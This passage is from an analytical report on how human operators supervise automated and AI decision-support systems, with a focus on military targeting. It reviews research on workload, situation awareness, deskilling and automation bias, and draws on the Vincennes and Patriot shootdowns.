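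Adding the measured waits to the formula cut the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36 percent with automatic firing and by up to 67 percent in the other versions. Most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues. The experimenters counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so the operator may have been thinking for some of that time. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the four reliably. The experimenters could trace the long queues to the time operators spent on the schedule, so that mechanism is more convincing than the percentages.

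In a larger experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 serving members of the US Navy supervise Tomahawk missiles that can change targets in flight. Cummings (2004) describes a simulator for this job with two screens, one of them a map of all missiles and targets. The missiles flew themselves, but the sailors had to reassign them to targets that appeared at short notice while also doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. At 16, their performance fell significantly on three separate objective measures, and so did their awareness of the situation.

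Cummings and colleagues later put the limit at 12 missiles per person. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the actual limit could lie anywhere in that range. Cummings and Guerlain compared their result with air traffic control, where controllers also did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent utilisation was a valid warning threshold.

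Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, had earlier tested the same three missile loads on 42 university students. They found that a table for comparing the options was useful, but they could not confirm previous estimates of how many missiles a person can handle. The number evidently depends on the supervisor, the tools and the task, so 12 is a poor figure to apply to another system. The 70 percent figure may not be a general threshold either, although it at least accounts for how long each task lasts.

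The missiles in both Tomahawk experiments also behaved alike. Cummings and colleagues suspected that the variety of tasks might limit operators more than the number of tasks. A target list can contain a launcher in a photograph, a voice on an intercept and a building that someone visited twice. A reviewer has to switch to a different way of thinking for each, and a count of the items would not show that extra effort.

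### When workload falls

Automation also reduced workload in some of the same research. Cummings and colleagues reviewed experiments by Dixon and others on operators of small drones. An autopilot freed the operators' attention, which helped them with flying and with other tasks, such as looking for targets. Audible alerts improved performance only on the tasks they were meant to support. The experimenters thought reliable automation might let one person fully control two drones instead of one, but performance still fell as workload rose, even with perfect automation.

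Across the studies in the review, operators managed 4 or 5 vehicles when software helped with navigation and asked them to approve its plans, and 8 to 12 when it did more without asking. The comparison is rough because the reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, and most of the original studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. More automation did not always improve performance. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, operators performed better when they had to approve each plan than when the software went ahead unless they objected.

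Automation reduced workload most clearly when it took over a whole task, such as keeping an aircraft level, so that the operator no longer had to think about it. Decision support probably reduces workload less, because the operator still has to make the judgment and now has an output to assess as well. The recent evidence does little to test this for military AI. The 2026 alert figures come from an electricity supplier, the 2025 work on decision speed is not about military tasks, and the Maven platform's figure of 100,000 users measures adoption rather than workload.

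Operators may not keep the time that a better interface saves them. Suppose one halves the hypothetical team's review time to 5 minutes. At 12 recommendations an hour, utilisation drops from 67 to 33 percent. A commander who sees three people busy a third of the time could move one of them elsewhere and let the software send 24 recommendations an hour. The remaining two would then be busy 100 percent of the time. Only a few recent operations have records of how many recommendations units had to review and how many people they had to do it.

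## How situation awareness is lost

An analyst can work through a queue of recommendations on time and still have little situation awareness of the area those recommendations concern. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies use, treats perception, comprehension and projection as separate levels of situation awareness. It covers only a limited area and the near future.

For an analyst, perception might be seeing that six trucks have stopped beside a river at four in the morning. Comprehension is recognising that the trucks carry bridging equipment and that the enemy therefore intends to cross. Projection is working out that the crossing could begin before dawn, which leaves the friendly platoon on the far bank about two hours to move. An analyst may count every truck but mistake them for a supply convoy, or recognise the bridging equipment but assume that the crossing is a day away.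 Comprehension also affects perception, because an analyst who expects a supply convoy is less likely to look closely at what the trucks are carrying.

Operators of automated systems have to keep track of the automation's state as well as the system it controls, and Endsley treats these as separate kinds of awareness. For AI, the National Academies committee would have awareness of the automation include what the software is working on, whether its data are valid, how confident it is and what it will do next. An operator with a good mental model of the software can still lack this information. For example, an analyst may know that the map shows only recent imagery but not that the feed stopped two hours ago, and so mistake a two-hour-old image of an empty road for a current one.

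### Measuring awareness

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first list what a person in a given job needs to know. They then run a simulation, stop it at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions at each level of awareness, such as where the nearest friendly unit is, which aircraft is a threat and which will arrive first. The simulator holds the correct answers, so researchers can score the replies without relying on participants' opinions of their own awareness.

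Critics object that SAGAT tests memory. An operator may not remember an aircraft's altitude but know where to find it, and would still be able to see the display outside the experiment. A rival method leaves the displays visible and measures how quickly operators answer. SAGAT's pauses might also disturb the task or teach participants to prepare for the next set of questions, although Endsley found no measurable effect on performance in her own tests with fighter pilots. A more basic problem for intelligence work is that the researcher has to know the truth and decide in advance which parts of it matter, and nobody can do either with confidence in a real operation.

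The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, several of them military, in which situation awareness scores predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many studies found no link, and some of the links may not be causal. In the Tomahawk experiment, one of the 47, the extra workload could have lowered awareness and performance separately.

### Three routes to the loss

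In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris describe three ways automation might reduce awareness. First, people may monitor a system less, because vigilance is tiring and because they come to trust the system.

Operators may also keep looking but process what they see passively. A staff officer who plots enemy positions by hand has to decide whether two reports concern the same unit, and notices likely errors, such as a report that places a tank company in a swamp. An officer who reads the finished map sees the same symbols without having to think about them.

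The third route is poorer feedback, because automation often removes cues that came with doing the job. A symbol that updates itself shows a forward unit's position, but an officer who telephones the unit for it may also hear gunfire, or doubt in the caller's voice.

Endsley and Kiris tested these ideas on a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped participants make decisions. There were five levels of help, from least to most: participants decided alone, the system offered advice, it acted with the participant's consent, it acted unless the participant objected, and it decided everything. The system then failed, and participants had to carry on without it.

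Endsley and Kiris found that people who had been working with automation had lower awareness and took longer to make decisions after it failed. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation and smaller where people had kept some control. Participants could still report the basic facts but were worse at saying what the facts meant for the task, so the loss was mainly one of comprehension. This helps to distinguish passive processing from the other two routes, because someone who had stopped looking, or whose display no longer showed the facts, should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

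If they are right, ordering people to "monitor the system carefully" will not help much, since their participants were apparently monitoring it already. But this was one laboratory task, and the participants did not have months of experience to draw on. Endsley and David Kaber later got a partly different result with a dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose among the options. Taking a decision away from people can evidently free their attention for the situation, although in a headquarters they could just as well spend it on the next item in the queue.

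### What a filter hides

AI adds a way to lose situation awareness that the 1995 experiment did not cover. Participants in that study could see the facts but failed to make sense of them. An operator who receives only the items that software has selected cannot perceive the rest.

Suppose the software scans 1,000 detections, of which 50 are enemy vehicles. It shows the analyst 60, and 45 of those are real. An analyst who checks all 60 can work out that the software is right three times in four, but not that it has found 90 percent of the enemy vehicles, because the five it missed are among the 940 detections it did not show. An audit of a random tenth of those hidden detections would miss all five about 59 percent of the time.

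Selection can also damage comprehension. If the software detects vehicles on roads more reliably than vehicles under trees, the enemy will appear to keep to the roads, and the analyst may plan accordingly. The same problem is harder to spot in a written summary. Suppose a chatbot condenses 40 reports into a page and leaves out the one that mentions families sheltering in a warehouse. An analyst could trace every sentence on the page to its source, find each one accurate, and still not know about the families.

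An enemy can exploit this. The National Academies committee distinguishes obvious attacks, such as shutting down a sensor, from subtle ones that corrupt the data flowing into a system. An operator can see that something is wrong when a screen goes blank, but may not notice corrupted data.

Operators who make better decisions with a decision-support system may still have lost situation awareness. *Impacts of Decision Support Systems on Cognition and Performance for Intelligence Gathering* (Frame et al., 2023) describes two experiments on planning collection routes. In the first, each map showed a pair of routes for two trucks, and participants picked the best overall plan. Those who used the system were more likely to rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which led them to better routes. In the second, each map showed one route, and participants picked the best two in sequence. The system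 improved their decisions directly and made the task feel less demanding.

These are real benefits, and shortcuts are often sensible, but measuring strategy, route choice and workload does not measure situation awareness. A planner can pick the best route without knowing which collection point will have to be dropped if a truck breaks down, and the paper notes that plans may have to change mid-operation. A related experiment by Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, studied performance and trust in a simulated delivery-truck dispatch. Stopping either task halfway and asking participants about the rejected routes would show whether the better decisions came with a better or worse understanding of the problem.

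### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, over the southern Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's recollections. They reported their findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Navy was investigating itself, but the tape evidence is more credible because it reflects badly on the Navy's own crew.

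The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

At the level of perception, the crew got two facts wrong. One was altitude:

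| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes that crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | between 6,000 and 10,000 |

The aircraft climbed throughout, but in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, the officers heard that it was descending. Most of these reports came from the tactical information coordinator, whose console displayed the correct altitude.

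The other error concerned the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Aegis recorded only a Mode III code from the airliner, but the identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen and assumed that his query device was following it, so he attributed the code to the airliner. The device was still set to the distance he had first chosen, near the airfield, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

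The false code then affected comprehension, and an operator labelled the contact an F-14 on the large screen. The label made sense because intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but no one else challenged the label. The error carried over into projection, and the officers expected an attack from an airliner that was climbing to 14,000 feet on its way to Dubai.

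The belief that the contact was an F-14 came before the reports of a descent, so the error did not simply move up the levels from perception. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what they already believe. The investigators also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers himself. The aircraft was about 12 miles away at about 12,000 feet, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have sounded like a descent.

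Memory also accounts for some of the discrepancy. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the investigators matched to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. A freeze before the launch would have shown what he believed at the time, but the investigators had only his later testimony.

The correct altitude was available in the room but did not reach Rogers, who needed it. The National Academies define team situation awareness as each member having the awareness their job requires, and by that standard the team failed. The large screens could not display altitude in real time. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," the adviser told the investigators. On the frigate *Sides*,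 18 miles away, two crew members recalled judging the aircraft to be a pilgrimage flight, and the captain considered it no threat, though their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them.

It is unclear how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings.

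A less official explanation is that the track numbers Aegis assigned caused confusion. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about the contact by its old number, 4474, which the computer had since given to an American jet descending elsewhere. The US Department of Defense timeline fits part of this account. An operator briefly selected a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew attributed to the airliner. However, investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, so this explanation is possible but not established.

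*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the shootdown as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion, the rejection of output that deserves to be followed, can do. The investigation does not support the paper's claim that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. An operator had entered the contact's first designation, "unknown, assumed enemy". The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the contact was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used that mode.

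Aegis therefore produced no identification for the crew to reject. It did have the right altitude and code, and the chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought that Rogers might not have fired had he used the system's data alone. But the adviser never looked at the altitude, so he did not reject it out of distrust. The supervisor's mistake with the transponder was closer to overtrust than aversion, because he believed a reading without knowing where it came from.

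### Is "lost awareness" an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as situation awareness and complacency relabel a problem instead of breaking it down into parts that researchers can examine. Explanations that use these terms can be circular. For example, if someone says the *Vincennes* crew shot down an airliner because they had lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of that loss is the shooting itself, no observation could disprove the explanation.

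The case largely supports them. Three things explain the error: a query device that did not follow its target, a large screen that did not show altitudes, and an adviser who listened to what others said instead of reading his console. Each could be fixed, and the investigators recommended changes to the first two. Adding that the crew had "lost situation awareness" does not identify anything else to fix. "Scenario fulfillment" is open to the same criticism, since the medical specialists inferred it from the misreading it was supposed to explain.

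Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had devised the four stages of automation, replied in 2008. They held that situation awareness is distinct from performance, because a person can understand a situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and choose well by luck. Researchers can therefore measure the two separately and test whether one predicts the other. They also cited a large body of experiments and argued that the concept of situation awareness helps people diagnose what has gone wrong and decide what to change.

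Explaining poor performance by a loss of situation awareness is less circular in experiments than in accident reports, because experiments can measure awareness separately. Endsley and Kiris measured it directly instead of inferring it from participants' slow decisions, and found that comprehension fell but perception did not. If both had fallen, they would have had reason to blame poor monitoring. After an accident there is usually no such measurement, so "loss of situation awareness" describes the outcome more than it explains it.

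The same kind of test would work for military AI. An exercise could give half the analysts a ranked target list and the other half the raw reports, stop without warning, and ask both groups questions about the area. The organisers would then remove the list and hide a new threat in the reports. If both groups had answered equally well but those who had used the list took much longer to find the threat, the delay could not be due to a lack of awareness, at least as the questions measured it.

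## Taking over when the system fails

When a decision-support system goes wrong, the operator has to notice the failure, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. The time this takes is the sum of four delays:

time to recover = noticing + diagnosing + choosing + acting

Someone who supervises a system instead of doing the task can take longer to notice a failure, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. Suppose a target list stops receiving one of its image feeds. An analyst who compiles the list by hand notices when they next try to open an image from that feed, but a supervisor sees a list that looks normal. Even if the supervisor becomes suspicious, the lack of new targets could be due to a broken feed, a forgotten filter, an updated model or a lull in enemy activity. Choosing a response requires an up-to-date picture of the area, which the supervisor may have to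 rebuild. They may then have to compile the list by hand, which they may not have done for months.

In an invented example, an analyst working by hand finishes the four steps in 20 minutes (2, 5, 3 and 10), while a supervisor takes 60 (15, 15, 10 and 20). If the list is needed in half an hour, only the analyst finishes in time. An alarm that immediately signalled the broken feed would save the supervisor 15 minutes, but the list would still take 45.

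The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who helped design the four-stage scheme, links the early delays to lost situation awareness. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, he writes that people who stop looking at the underlying process don't notice the failure, and people who don't understand what the automation is doing intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. The airline crew whose computer failed to start the descent noticed the problem but lost 90 knots while trying to diagnose it. Wickens also points out that when a system fails in 0.1 percent of cases, a typical user may never have seen a failure before a critical one occurs.

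### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to include handling abnormal conditions. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, and less other work, just when they are out of practice and their workload has jumped.

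Her example of a lost skill is moving a plant to a new output level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The swings also make diagnosis harder, because the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong.

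Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In that time they made predictions and decisions about the process, which raw readings do not provide. An operator who has only been supervising, and who must act within seconds, has to work without most of these.

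Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it no longer can, and the operator then takes over a plant in much worse condition. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Data-fusion software could have the same problem if it replaced a lost sensor's data with estimates from the remaining sensors.

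Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions is an impossible task if the computer makes them faster than a person can and uses more information. The operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide which results to accept.

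That conclusion is too strong for some decision support, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An analyst who could never search 10,000 images may need only a few seconds to see that the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher. Bainbridge's point holds better for a ranking that combines hundreds of weak clues, where the analyst has no comparable way to see that the order is wrong.

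She thought the problem was milder where operators deal with alarms throughout the day, because they get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. So the systems that need people least often may require the most spending on training, which she called perhaps the final irony. Her paper draws on earlier studies but is mostly argument, and it does not establish how large the losses are or which kinds of automation cause them.

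### Better routine work, worse recovery

One hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main quantitative support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

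Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated and ranked the results in the same way, treating conditions without a statistically significant difference as ties. They then calculated how closely the two orders matched. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
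|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The workload result was of borderline statistical significance, and two experiments found a strong rise in workload. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness, which is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism that such reasoning is circular. The method uses rankings, so it measures how consistently performance fell, but not by how many seconds or mistakes.

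The losses were largest where systems began to choose actions. In the six experiments that compared software that only informed people with software that also selected an action, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

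A plausible explanation for the boundary is that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An analyst who has to choose among five targets must compare them, and so learns which roads are open, which units are nearby and why the fourth target is a poor choice. If the software selects the target, the analyst can approve it without making those comparisons. The loss of comprehension that Endsley and Kiris found fits this account. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, that AI often replaces the human analysis it was meant to support, which may make the decision-maker a passive supervisor.

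An experiment with a simulated weapons task gives some support for leaving the final decision to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots performed a simulated mission by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. They also tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than by hand, so they could stay involved without giving up all the benefits of automation.

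Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the system fails. In a hypothetical case, software that selects targets leads to the right decision in 95 of 100 routine cases but only 40 of 100 when it fails. Software that only informs gets 85 and 70. With *p* as the share of cases in which the system fails, the two are equal when:

10 × (1 − *p*) = 30 × *p*

This gives *p* = 25 percent, so the more automated system is better unless it fails in more than a quarter of cases. But if mistakes during a failure do nine times as much harm as routine ones, the break-even point drops to about 3.6 percent. A commander can estimate the routine gain from daily use, but how often the system will fail and how much harm its failures will do are hard to know before a war, and an enemy will try to raise both.

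### The nuclear control room

All but four of the 18 experiments used students, and few were as complicated as a real workplace. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that such results would carry over to one. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their loss of faith to four of their own studies. In their reply to Kaber, they also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot scale up laboratory findings to predict performance in complex systems.

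Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of licensed operators tested the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test a valve failed to close. They report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

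Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns an aid that disappears or recommends the wrong step, whereas here a plant valve had failed and the procedure system had kept working correctly. An aid that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to such a failure. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

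Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a real difference, and the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. The crews did rate their out-of-the-loop problems as worse with more automation. Other critics noted that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to have been surprised after the first one, and that they had no competing task to distract them.

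Skraaning and Jamieson responded partly by questioning what researchers mean by a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue that a narrow definition leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. They have a point, because real automation seldom just switches off the way it does in many experiments. It may keep working as designed on a bad input, like the flight-management computer that still had the old cruising altitude. The operator has to deal with the combined result, regardless of which component an engineer would blame.

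The nuclear study is good evidence that a working aid need not make trained crews worse at handling a fault in the plant. The objection about the valve still seems decisive, though, so the study is weak evidence about an aid that misleads them. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* supports the more favourable view of automation in complex work. In a railway signalling simulation, workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation.

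Like the operators in the nuclear control room, command post staff are professionals who work as a team, so one may catch what another misses. But licensed reactor operators train for a known plant with written procedures. Military staffs rotate, do several jobs at once and face an opponent who changes the problem. Neither the student experiments nor the nuclear study can show how much military staffs would lose.

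The dispute suggests two tests for a headquarters. In one, the enemy does something unexpected while the software works correctly, like the stuck valve in the simulator. In the other, the software omits a unit, mislabels a convoy or recommends an unsuitable weapon. A staff could do well in the first test and badly in the second. Until such tests exist for the tools in use, it is reasonable to expect more risk from a platform that matches munitions to targets than from one that only displays the targets, because the staff has less reason to work through the choice of weapon.

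### Skills that fade

An analyst who has lost track of the current situation can catch up with an hour of reading, but one who has lost the ability to do the job may need weeks of practice to regain it. Bainbridge expected thinking skills to fade as well as physical ones, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

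In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

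The study did not follow pilots over time, so it could not show how much skill each had lost. The results are still discouraging for intelligence work, because the pilots kept their manual skills but had difficulty with the kind of thinking that makes up almost all of an analyst's work.

More recent evidence, involving AI, comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4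 percent of 648 patients after.

A drop of six percentage points is large for such a short period, but the study's design cannot establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The centres also did many more examinations after introducing the software, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients before and after were different people, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either group.

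Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder might partly reverse that habit, whereas a doctor who could no longer recognise the growths would need retraining. Either problem would harm a military unit that lost its software in the middle of an operation.

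A before-and-after study of experts also cannot show whether newcomers have the problem the National Academies warn of, because everyone in the study learned the job before the software arrived.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies airborne objects and can fire missiles with or without a person approving each launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

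The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the criteria for this class were too broad, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. The battery also lacked its normal communications equipment, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture.

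The British investigators thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. To accept that risk, the crew had to suspect that the computer had mislabelled the aircraft, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

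Operators had even less chance to intervene in the F/A-18 case. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how Patriot equipment displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The people involved thought they were only preparing to decide whether to shoot, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order once the launchers were ready.

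The Defense Science Board's 2005 report *Patriot System Performance* found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so much friendly traffic, even a tiny error rate matters. At a hypothetical rate of one dangerous misclassification per 10,000 sorties, a system would make about four such errors in a campaign of that size.

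The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, thought this would achieve little unless the crews became more expert. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises training that drilled crews in set routines and personnel practices that moved experienced people away from the consoles. He argues that if a crew cannot judge the computer's classification, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

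This remedy is limited when failures develop quickly. Bainbridge held that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. An army facing ballistic missiles may not have the option of going without such a system. It can still use different modes for different threats, and require a person to approve shots at slower objects that might be aircraft. But this division depends on classifying objects correctly, and in the Tornado case the computer had classified a piloted aircraft as a missile.

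## How system outputs bias decisions

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute and little information besides the computer's label, so they understandably followed it. But in experiments, people also follow wrong recommendations when the evidence against them is on the screen and there is time to check it. This tendency to give a system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it oneself, is called automation bias.

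Suppose software scans drone video of a road and draws a box around each military vehicle it detects. It labels a grain lorry as a rocket launcher and misses a real launcher under some trees. An analyst who approves the label, although the video clearly shows a lorry, makes a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation. An analyst who would have found the real launcher by watching the video, but looks only at the boxes, makes an omission error by missing something the system did not flag.

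Complacency means checking a system less often than its reliability warrants. If the software mislabels one box in ten and the analyst opens the video for only one in 50, the analyst is probably complacent, even in a week when every label is right. Complacency makes both errors more likely, but people can make them without it. For example, an analyst may open the video, look at the lorry for several seconds and still see a launcher because the software labelled it as one.

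Wickens, Clegg and colleagues argue in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that wrong advice from a system triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. They studied both at the first failure after a run of correct advice, when people had been given no reason to be suspicious.

Accepting a wrong recommendation is not always a sign of bias. If haze hides the lorry and the software has been right 95 percent of the time, approving its label may be reasonable even if the label turns out to be wrong. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to show that people ignored better evidence or did worse than they would have without the system. Many experiments do not show this. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the research and found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant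 compared with a control condition.

### Why people defer

One cause of automation bias is the effort of checking a system's output. Reading a label is quicker than watching a video, and this shortcut is useful if the label is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

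Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also made fewer corrections, which suggests that some people defer because they think the system knows better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, who found that merely knowing advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had or with their own interests.

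People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine, much as members of a group sometimes leave work to one another. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians may hand responsibility to the software, and reports that the effect is strongest when the software classifies a case as normal. In targeting, the equivalent would be a message that the software has detected no civilians nearby.

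Finally, operators become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey found in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They also proposed a model that connects the causes.

The model starts with a person's tendency to become complacent, which depends on their attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the system has been. Whether it affects their behaviour depends on the situation, especially how much else they have to do. If it does, they either stop looking at the raw data or look without taking it in. This has no visible consequences while the system is right, and every uneventful day makes them more likely to skip the next check. When the system is wrong, they make a commission or omission error. Noticing the error makes them more careful again, but analysts often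 never learn whether a target was what the software said it was.

The evidence linking attention to automation bias is mixed. Lyell and Coiera found that the bias appears to be associated with the mental effort a decision takes, not only with multitasking. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a simulation of prescribing software in which neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the number of automation bias errors. Removing distractions may therefore help less than the model implies.

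### The first experiments

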